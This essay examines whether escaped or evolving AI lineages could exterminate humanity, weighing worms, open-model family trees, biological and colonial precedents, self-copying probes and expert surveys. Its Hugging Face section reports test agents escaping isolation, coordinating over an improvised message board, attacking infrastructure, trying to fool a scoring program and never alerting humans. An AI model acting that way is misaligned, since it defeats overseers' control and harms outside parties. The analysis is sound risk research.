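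No worm has permanently taken over the internet, but people rarely eliminate a successful one completely. Conficker, which appeared in 2008 and infected millions of computers, was still running on hundreds of thousands of them years later.

Worms are weak evidence about evolution because they hardly vary unless a person rewrites them. Some viruses encrypt each copy differently to avoid detection, but the decrypted instructions stay the same. A random change to ordinary software usually breaks it or does nothing useful. Ray had to design Tierra's programming language so that mutated programs would often still run.

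Boudry expects escaped AI systems to meet the same kind of resistance as computer viruses. But worms can't plan, and an AI agent might get around defenses that stop them. In 2017 a security researcher largely stopped the WannaCry worm by registering a web address that the worm checked before spreading. WannaCry had no way to recognize the countermeasure and try something else.

However, the people who write worms can plan. Conficker's creators released new versions as defenders blocked the old ones, but the defenders still contained the worm. AI systems might produce new versions in minutes instead of weeks, so Conficker's containment is reassuring only if the defenders' AI systems can keep up.

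### Family trees of open models

Open-weight models vary much more than worms do, because people modify them on purpose. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They linked modified models to the ones they came from and found that models in the same family tend to resemble each other.

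Two models with the same parent were typically more alike than a parent and its offspring. This makes sense if many developers make the same changes to the same model, but it would be odd if the changes were random. These model families have variation and inheritance, but people choose the changes and which models to copy.

Licences tended to become more permissive from parent model to offspring, often in violation of the parent's licence. This resembles Hendrycks's argument about constraints, since restrictions could disappear from a lineage without anyone planning it. But a licence is only a legal label, and losing its restrictions doesn't make a model more dangerous to people.

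### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal system and got onto the internet.

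Afterwards, OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning for six days. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

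One agent asked for help with an impossible task, and within hours more than 50 agents were using a message board. The first agent then gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger computing budget. The newer agent went on to direct work involving hundreds of others. Agents took on separate jobs, asked each other to stop risky experiments, and sometimes argued.

The agents hadn't agreed on any of this beforehand, but their training had prepared them for it. In May, an agent that couldn't reach a file during training had left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to reply. OpenAI believes agents learned this from training with an official collaboration tool, and that further training reinforced it. In one training run, serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply.

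On July 6 OpenAI erased an earlier message board, and agents built a new one within two days. Deleting the messages had not removed the model's tendency to send them. That tendency came from training rather than from competition between lineages, but every agent running on the model inherited it.

Most of the agents were also copies of one another. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% ran on the same unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% joined it. One would expect this of near-copies, and it doesn't show that models from rival companies would join each other. Wijk and colleagues say that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too, and link to a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during its cyber tests.

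OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled other agents. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for its public products could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

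But rare combinations of circumstances come up more often when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

People were also slow to understand what was happening. OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board in May, and in late June responders decided they didn't need to stop a test in which agents were using one. OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity behind the Hugging Face attack until July 19, six days after the attack ended. By then, a large share of the agents had stopped running for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face had locked out the rest.

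### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about or reach the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
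| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers that the test required, and they could have simply submitted them. But they believed that the scoring program would check the records of their work and disqualify answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Hundreds of agents attacked a company partly for this reason, though OpenAI wasn't using such a check.

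None of the motives in the table involves hostility to people. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often tried to deceive the scoring program and get past automated security checks, but rarely seemed to try to deceive people. One of the clearest exceptions was an agent that gave malicious code a misleading description.

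The agents showed considerable loyalty to each other. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test, so that others could learn from the results. One considered whether to sacrifice its large remaining budget, then decided its own chances were probably already close to zero. Wijk and colleagues noticed none of the free-riding that the earlier argument about selfishness would lead one to expect.

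But agents that thought they were already disqualified had little to lose by helping. In the earlier model of a rebellion, the AI that humans already planned to delete was in the same position. The agents also had nothing to divide afterwards, since one agent could pass the test without making another fail. An alliance to take over the world would have to hold together while its members argued over how to divide what they gained.

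Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. The same agents otherwise carried on hacking. One justified this by reasoning that its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it.

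In about 1,300 transcripts, the researchers found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert humans, and none of an agent doing it. This weakens the case for any plan that relies on one AI exposing the others. The agents were near-copies in similar situations, so their decisions weren't independent. If they had been, zero reports in 1,300 cases would suggest that fewer than about one in 400 agents would report. Some agents also saw no way to contact anyone, and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting.

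Wijk and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although they write that every removal important to their conclusions is disclosed in it. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

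The investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The attack is strong evidence that AI agents can organise themselves against their operators' wishes, but much weaker evidence about whether they would kill anyone, because no agent needed to harm a person to pass the test.

### Calls for extermination on Moltbook

AI agents have called for the end of humanity on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in late January 2026. People set up the agents and connect them to the site. Within days of the launch, screenshots of agents founding religions and declaring humans obsolete had spread around the world.

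Such posts were rare. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 646 anti-human posts among the 137,485 made in the first nine days, or 0.47%, compared with 13,644 pro-human posts. These figures are rough because the researchers searched for keywords, and they describe the anti-human posts as often satirical. One post that wasn't obviously a joke, "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" by an agent named "evil", received 2,966 comments.

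Vote totals on Moltbook are poor evidence of what agents liked. The post with the most upvotes, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718, or about 27 for each of the 27,269 agents in the study, and another post explained how to exploit a flaw in the voting system.

It is also hard to know which posts came from agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists found that people could post directly as any agent. Someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several famous screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

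Li tried to separate human activity from agent activity by the timing of posts. The agents' software normally wakes them at regular intervals, such as every four hours, so irregular posting suggests that a person told them to post. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one that posts erratically may score above 1. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced.

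The first agent to post anti-human content scored 0.88, which is in the unclear range. Li has stronger evidence from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, and Li concludes that people had been sustaining them.

That is plausible, but the fashion for manifestos might also have passed on its own. Li's account of the shutdown is also inconsistent. Li writes in one place that human-influenced agents returned first because the others had to wait for their owners to reconnect them, and in another that autonomous agents resumed first because they didn't need reconnecting.

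The timing of posts could also make human influence look smaller than it was. Owners write a file describing their agent's personality, so someone could describe a villain once and leave the agent to post on schedule. An agent interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) described itself as its user's agent, "not an independent voice." Some of the hostility may still have come from the models themselves, but nobody has shown how much.

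No one appears to have traced any attack on people to these posts. The agents on Moltbook rarely had conversations. Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments replied to the original post rather than to another comment, and that only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. The clearest coordination was commercial. In the largest operation they found, 136 agent names posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, had the same problem to solve and could check whether each other's answers worked.

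Hostile posts could still affect later AI systems that trained on them, though posts written by people could have much the same effect. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B, on about 232,000 Moltbook posts. Its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7% in the most heavily trained version. Training on the same number of Reddit posts lowered it to 21.4%. On a separate test of misaligned answers, the Reddit versions did slightly worse than the Moltbook versions after medium and heavy training, though the scores varied a lot.

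## Precedents from biology, human history and astronomy

AI agents have existed for only a few years, so their record can't show what AI lineages would do over centuries. Writers on both sides therefore argue from older cases in which a stronger population met a weaker one.

### Species that met stronger competitors

Moravec wrote in *Robot* that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors," and Joy quoted the passage in his essay. Moravec's example was South America, which was an island until a land bridge joined it to North America about three million years ago. In his account, northern mammals eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years because their bodies and brains worked slightly better. He expected robots to do the same to people in a completely free market, though he thought taxes and other government interference would give people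 some protection.

The fossil record is more mixed. South America's large pouched predators had probably died out before northern cats arrived to compete with them. Opossums and armadillos moved north and still live in the United States. Giant ground sloths shared both continents with northern mammals for more than two million years. Northern lineages did better overall, but many southern ones survived alongside them. Unlike the marsupials, people can notice that they are losing and change the rules of the competition.

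### The loss of the large mammals

The ground sloths of the American mainland died out only after people arrived. On Caribbean islands that people reached thousands of years later, sloths survived thousands of years longer. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly two-thirds of the world's genera of large mammals disappeared. Researchers still disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed.

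Hunters could have caused these extinctions without noticing. Suppose a population of slow-breeding animals can grow by at most 2% a year, and hunters kill 2.5% of the animals each year. Each year the population shrinks to 1.02 × 0.975, or about 99.45%, of its size the year before. It falls by only about 15% in 30 years, but after 2,000 years a population of a million is down to about 16.

The hunters lived in scattered bands that never formed a bloc or decided to exterminate anything. Their example makes human extinction more plausible, but it also suggests that AI wouldn't have to unite or decide to exterminate humans, because a more capable species can wipe out others without doing either.

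Boudry treats the large mammals as an exception because humans, a uniquely intelligent species, were competing with "large and dumb animals." Escaped AI systems would have to compete with domesticated ones that worked for people. This difference is real, but it protects people only if the domesticated systems keep working for them, and investigators found no agent that alerted a human during the Hugging Face attack. Domesticated systems built on a different model from the attackers might do better.

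### Parasites and their hosts

Boudry points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. One reason is that they spread less easily as hosts become scarce. Suppose each infected animal infects three others when hosts are plentiful, and that this number falls in proportion to the number of hosts. Once two-thirds of the hosts are gone, each infected animal infects only one other. If hosts become any rarer, the infection starts to die out.

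As with Tierra's parasites, this limit holds only while the parasite depends on its host. Biologists have linked a chytrid fungus to the presumed extinction of about 90 amphibian species. The fungus can persist in hardier species, so it continues to infect vulnerable frogs even when few are left. An AI lineage that needs people to run its power stations resembles an ordinary parasite, while one with its own robots and power stations resembles the fungus.

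Most parasites come from outside their hosts, but people are making AI themselves. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses cancers that spread from one animal to another, which are a closer parallel. Thousands of years ago, cells in one dog escaped the body's controls on growth, and their descendants still pass between dogs as a tumour. A similar cancer has killed most of the Tasmanian devils in many areas since the 1990s.

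These cancers support the first premise, because they began inside a host and became separate lineages that evolve on their own. They are also hard to get rid of, like most diseases. People have eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest. But dogs are flourishing despite their tumour, and the devils have survived so far. Unlike an AI, a cancer cell can't build itself another place to live.

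### Livestock and pets

Animals under human control can be very numerous. The world has about 1.5 billion cattle, while the last known aurochs, the wild species cattle descend from, died in Poland in 1627. In the evolutionary sense, cattle are much fitter than aurochs were, although most have little freedom and die young.

The number of horses depends on what people want from them. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 but about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them. Owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter, though nobody wanted to exterminate them. The species survived largely because some people still enjoyed riding.

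Domestication is therefore a precedent for losing control without dying out, as in Butler's ending. The economics writer Noah Smith has suggested that humans could end up as AI's pets, an argument that Boudry disputes. The comparison assumes that AI systems would have a use for people, as farmers keep cows for milk and people keep dogs for company. If they had no use for people, people would be in the position of the aurochs, which were hunted and lost their land to farms.

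### The merger that produced complex cells

Two populations can also merge. Roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, a single-celled organism from a different branch of life. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply energy to the cells of animals and plants. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, and the cell's nucleus controls most of what they do.

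The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in PNAS in 2025 that humans and AI could combine in a similar way into a single evolutionary individual, a unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the centre of information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of such a merger in people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions, and in AI's influence on whom they choose as partners.

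Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a law that requires parents to copy the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices. If some combinations of people and devices led to more children than others, natural selection would act on the combination, even if nobody put AI into human genes.

Rainey uses an experiment on 60 small communities of bacteria to illustrate how an outside rule can keep partners together. Each community contained two strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Every two days, researchers chose half the communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities with the most even mixture of red and green, both strains survived.

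Law could similarly protect people in a partnership with faster-growing AI, as long as someone kept enforcing it. Rainey expects partners to become more dependent on each other until they need no outside rule. But 35 human generations would take almost a thousand years, and AI systems could change beyond recognition in that time.

Companies might merge with AI sooner. Rainey (2026) suggests that a company could store its routines and knowledge in an AI system, then copy the system to a new site and recruit staff there. Companies would then have offspring that resembled them, and competition would favour those that copied themselves reliably. Such companies would probably keep only employees who did what the AI system required.

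Rainey and Hochberg warn that AI could become unpredictable and possibly uncontrollable if it began to evolve in a Darwinian way. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they also think it is hard to predict whether a merger would be beneficial. Hochberg does not see a merger as necessarily threatening, because earlier mergers also reduced autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. Rainey's papers also warn that governments or religious groups could tamper with inherited AI to control behaviour, and that humans could end up in a subordinate role like that of mitochondria, despite having created AI.

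A merger between humans and AI makes extermination less likely, by analogy with a cell, which would normally die if it destroyed its mitochondria. But in 2016 biologists reported that a microbe from a chinchilla's gut had lost its mitochondria completely. It had acquired bacterial genes that did the one essential job its mitochondria still had. People in a merged system would likewise be safe only while nothing else could do their part.

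### When conquerors kill

Human history offers better evidence than biology about the fourth premise, because people, unlike animals and cells, can plan an extermination. That premise is that a group in power would choose to kill everyone in a weaker one.

Conquerors have often preferred ruling a population to exterminating it. A small number of British officials and soldiers governed hundreds of millions of Indians, whose taxes and labour made the empire worth having. Spain also wanted the native people of Mexico alive as workers, but their population still fell by perhaps 80% or more within a century. Epidemics caused most of the deaths, and forced labour and hunger made the epidemics worse.

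Settlers who wanted land rather than labour had more reason to remove the people who lived on it, a contrast the historian Patrick Wolfe drew in a 2006 article on settler colonialism. In the United States, slaveholders grew richer when the people they enslaved had children, but Native American families lived on land that settlers wanted. In California, the Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 in 1870, according to the historian Benjamin Madley. Disease and hunger killed many of them, but militias also hunted people down with state and federal funding. This supports Soares's argument about resources. However, settlers needed the particular valleys where people lived, while AI systems could take energy and materials from elsewhere in the solar system.

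Fear and revenge can turn conquest into extermination. The Herero of German South West Africa, now Namibia, rose against colonial rule in January 1904. In October, after defeating them, General Lothar von Trotha ordered his soldiers to shoot any Herero man found within German territory and drive out the women and children. The governor had objected that the colony needed the Herero as herders and labourers. Berlin withdrew the order in December, partly because the Herero were useful as workers, but this came too late for most of them. Thousands had already died in the desert, and many more died in forced-labour camps.

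Fear alone is not enough to cause mass killing, however. The political scientist Barbara Harff compared 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder followed in 35 of them, or 28%. Such killing was more likely when a country's rulers held an ideology that excluded some group, when it had happened there before, and when the country traded little with the rest of the world. The trade result fits Salib and Goldstein's argument that trade could keep the peace between people and AI systems. But governments that trade a lot may be less violent for other reasons.

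Mass killing also needs organisation. Benjamin Valentino argued in *Final Solutions* (2004) that small groups of leaders usually plan mass killings, often after other ways of achieving their aims have failed. The leaders need enough people to carry out the killing, but the rest of the population only has to stand aside. An AI bloc could likewise be a small minority of AI systems if the others did nothing to stop it.

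Some differences between AI systems and people who commit genocide would make extermination easier, while others would weaken the motive for it. People who commit genocide need the cooperation of others, who may refuse, but AI systems that controlled weapons directly would not need this cooperation. Outside armies ended some genocides, including the Holocaust in 1945, but AI systems that governed the whole world would face none. Many killers believed that their victims would otherwise destroy or rule them. AI systems that were secure in power would have less reason to believe this, and they would have no ethnic hatred unless they learned it from people.

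### The Berserker hypothesis

Only astronomy could provide evidence about machines over millions of years. Tipler (1980) argued that intelligent life probably does not exist elsewhere in the galaxy, because its machines would already be here. He meant self-copying probes like those in Kowald's model. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* explains that such probes could build each new generation from materials at the star they had reached, so a lack of resources wouldn't stop them from spreading.

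If the number of probes doubles with each generation, one probe becomes more than 100 billion after 37 generations, about one for every star in the Milky Way. Travel takes longer than copying. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe moving at 1% of the speed of light would need ten million years to cross it, which is only about 0.2% of the Earth's age.

Another explanation for the silence is the Berserker hypothesis, named after Saberhagen's stories, which proposes that self-copying machines have spread through the galaxy and destroy other life. Brin (1983), in *The 'Great Silence'*, a review of explanations for the absence of aliens, calls them "deadly probes" and finds them consistent with all the facts. Life could arise often, become intelligent and travel between stars, and the galaxy would still be quiet because the probes destroyed each civilisation soon after it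 discovered radio. One hostile civilisation in 10,000 might be enough to start this. In another article, *Xenology*, Brin considers whether a civilisation might have released such machines by accident, which would be closer to the AI scenario.

Tipler's critics doubted that anyone would build self-copying probes. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of letters that Physics Today printed in March 1982, the astronomer Frank Drake objected that Tipler had assumed "the possible to be the inevitable." Drake calculated that launching one probe at a tenth of the speed of light would use as much energy as the United States produced in a century. But a civilisation would have to supply that energy only once if the probe's copies could make their own fuel.

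The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that wise civilisations would refuse to build such probes because copying errors could make them dangerous. In an extreme case, the machines might convert their makers into more probes. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that a civilisation does not have a single will. Once the technology becomes easy enough, a few people who ignore the ban could release a probe. The same difficulty affects any attempt to control AI lineages for thousands of years.

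### Probes that eat other probes

In another letter in the Physics Today collection, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj suggested that the probes would eventually turn on each other. A finished probe is a convenient source of refined materials, so a mutant that no longer recognised other probes as its own kind might dismantle them to make copies of itself. If this kept the number of probes low, it could explain why nobody has seen one.

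Forgan tested this idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and prey. For a single star, they are:

dR/dt = b₁R(1 − R/K) − d₁RP

dP/dt = b₂PR − d₂P

- R is the number of prey probes, in thousands, and P is the number of predators.
- K is the largest number of prey that the star's resources can support.
- b₁ and b₂ measure how fast prey and predators multiply.
- d₁ measures how fast predators destroy prey, and d₂ how fast predators break down.

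The number of predators stops changing when R = d₂/b₂. Forgan set b₂ and d₂ to 1 and K to 20, which leaves 1,000 prey probes at equilibrium around a star that could support 20,000. He then linked 500 stars so that probes could travel between them. The numbers settled down in some runs and kept rising and falling in others, but large numbers of prey always survived. Forgan concludes that predation doesn't explain why we haven't seen any probes, although he accepts that one could be undetected in the outer solar system.

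Forgan's predators can multiply only by eating other probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think this is unrealistic, because a mutant could probably still use the raw materials that its ancestors used. When they added this ability to the equations, the predators kept multiplying even after prey became scarce. They drove the original probes to extinction and then spread through the galaxy. Like the chytrid fungus, the predators were so destructive because they didn't depend on their victims.

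Their model ignores distance, but distance might save some of the original probes. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that the originals have a head start and are spreading in every direction. Predators that stop to copy themselves as often as the originals do could never catch the originals at the edge.

In both models the danger comes from machines that no longer recognise their relatives. This counts against the third premise, because a lineage that spreads and mutates for long enough may split into hostile groups. The split might not help people, since both groups could want the same raw materials.

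### What an empty sky can tell us

The silence has many possible explanations besides Berserkers. Intelligent life might be extremely rare. Freitas's *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* suggests that advanced civilisations might value knowledge more than raw materials and so explore without exploiting what they find. Brin's review ends with the hope that older species are keeping quiet for our sake, as adults do in a nursery. Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014) notes that some explanations are far more plausible than others.

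All these explanations predict an empty sky, so seeing one doesn't help us choose between them. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that intelligent life is too rare to notice, a 30% chance that civilisations stay at home or keep quiet, a 19% chance that they spread visibly, and a 1% chance that Berserkers destroy them. An empty sky rules out only visible spreading. The other probabilities rise in proportion, so the chance of Berserkers goes from 1% to about 1.2%.

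The lack of any detected alien civilization is even weaker evidence that AI systems usually exterminate the species that build them. If they did, and then gathered resources across the galaxy, astronomers might expect to see signs of the AI systems instead of their makers. An AI that killed its makers and then stayed at home or broke down would leave nothing to see, but so would a species that never built an AI.

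Our own survival is also poor evidence of safety. If Berserkers had destroyed 99% of the planets where intelligent life would otherwise have appeared, all observers would live on the remaining 1%. They would find that no Berserker had visited their planet, however common Berserkers were.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a partial way around this problem in 2005. If something regularly sterilised planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before much of the destruction had happened. The Earth formed fairly late, so they estimated that such catastrophes strike a planet less than once in a billion years on average. But their estimate doesn't cover machines that wait for a radio signal before they attack. Our first strong broadcasts have travelled about 100 light years, reaching about four millionths of the area of the galaxy's disc.

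## Expert estimates over a century and over a millennium

None of these precedents gives a probability, so researchers have asked AI scientists and forecasters to estimate one. Their estimates range from one in a million to more than 50%, partly because they disagree about the risk and partly because they answered different questions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has run several surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2022 it contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 738 replied. Of these, 48% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction.

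*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the next survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in the autumn of 2023. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species," and their median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was within 100 years, and the median was again 5%. A third group was asked about the same outcome as a result of human inability to control AI, and the median was 10%.

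No one could consistently give those answers, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause the outcome. Respondents may have given the narrower question the higher answer because it described how things could go wrong. All three versions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so someone who expects AI systems to keep humans alive but powerless forever could give the same answer as someone who expects extermination.

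AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its survey in 2023. Only about one in seven replied, and people with strong views on the subject may have been more willing to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited but declined. He told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already worry about existential risk.

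AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that 1,489 people answered the question about extinction or permanent severe disempowerment, with a mean answer of 18% and a median of 10%. It doesn't specify which version of the question they answered, so the median may have doubled since 2023 or stayed the same. About a tenth of the people approached responded.

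Researchers also seem less worried when nobody asks them for a probability. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of respondents raised existential risk, while 11% raised malicious use and 7% raised jobs. These results are consistent with the probability estimates, since someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about something more likely.

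### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about extinction separately in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

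Both groups therefore thought extinction was much less likely than a catastrophe that left survivors. They had discussed their forecasts and had incentives to persuade each other, but neither changed the other's mind much.

### Sceptics and worried experts

FRI ran another study in April and May 2023, with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other.

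The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. During the project, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several participants attributed their changes to public and political reactions to the newly released GPT-4 rather than to the other side's arguments.

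At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about separate outcomes by 2100. "Powerful AI" here means AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

| Outcome by 2100 | Worried median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes extinction, but neither people nor AI systems intend it | 3% | 0.01% |
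| Humans intentionally use powerful AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Human population falls below half its 2023 level because of AI, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Humans develop powerful AI but don't deploy it widely | 4% | 20.4% |

The first row comes closest to the extermination scenario, but its question doesn't distinguish between one AI and many, or between values that changed over generations and values that were dangerous from the start. A bloc of AIs whose values had drifted is only one way powerful AI could intentionally cause extinction, so anyone who gave 12% for the first row should give a lower probability to extermination by such a bloc by 2100.

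The worried group thought intentional extinction was four times as likely as unintentional extinction, but Greenblatt estimated that most extinction after a takeover would result from industrial expansion. Part of the difference may come from how forecasters interpret "intentionally". The study's example of unintentional extinction is AI systems releasing so much carbon dioxide that much of the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If an AI covered the world's farmland with power plants, knowing that people would starve, forecasters could reasonably call the extinction intentional or unintentional.

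### The next thousand years

The researchers asked about extinction over 1,000 years only as part of a list of bad outcomes. The list included all three kinds of extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in median well-being below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Worried median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
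| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. The last row implies a 40% chance of a bad outcome within 1,000 years for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

The worried and sceptical medians were close over 1,000 years, but the longer period explains only part of this. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried median was about 170 times the sceptical one. For the longer list of outcomes, it was less than five times as high by 2100 and only a third higher over 1,000 years. Most of the fall in the ratio therefore came from adding milder outcomes. The gap in percentage points depended more on the period, at about 20 points for existential catastrophe by 2100, 27 for the longer list by 2100, and 10 for the longer list over 1,000 years.

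80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) says the result shows that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. This is correct, but a global surveillance state that made people miserable without killing anyone would also count as a catastrophe.

The worried group's figures add up to only about 4% for the nine centuries after 2100, compared with about 32% for the sceptics. The worried group mostly expects any AI catastrophe to happen this century. The sceptics' estimates therefore allow a higher probability that AI systems evolve for centuries before they turn on people. Even so, their figures imply a risk of about 12 percentage points in the 22nd century but only 2.4 per century after that, so they don't expect the risk to build up at a steady rate.

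Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future." The median was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics, though three sceptics said it would never happen. The typical worried participant thus expected displacement within about 20 years but gave only a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. Some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad.

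### Why they disagreed

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance, slightly more than the worried group's 88%. But the sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that robots would improve more slowly than software.

The sceptics also thought that few of the goals an AI might have would require killing everyone. One of them, whom the study calls Blake, pointed out that no society has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Blake also asked why an immortal AI would hurry, since it could sterilise people slowly instead of killing them. A moderator replied that the expansion of the universe puts more resources out of reach every year, and that humans might build a rival AI in the meantime.

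Another sceptical argument is that AI systems might not unite. If progress is smooth, no AI will be far ahead of all the others, and a large community of AI systems with different interests might prefer to uphold existing social and economic systems. A worried participant listed this among the sceptics' best arguments.

The worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals after humans arrived. Like Soares, they thought an AI might kill people to remove a threat or to take resources. They also doubted that safe AI systems would protect people, since a system with strict limits on its actions might be unable to stop a system without such limits.

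But not all the worried participants expected a takeover to end in extinction. One lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but keeps some humans alive, perhaps to trade with distant aliens. Another lowered theirs after finding that *Homo sapiens* had been less deadly to other human species than they had thought.

The two groups also calculated differently. Sceptics tended to list the things that must happen for humans to die out and multiply their probabilities, as in the earlier calculation with five premises. Worried participants tended to do the same for human survival. With five independent steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The first method assumes that humans survive if any one step fails, while the second assumes that they die out. The two groups disagreed about these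 assumptions.

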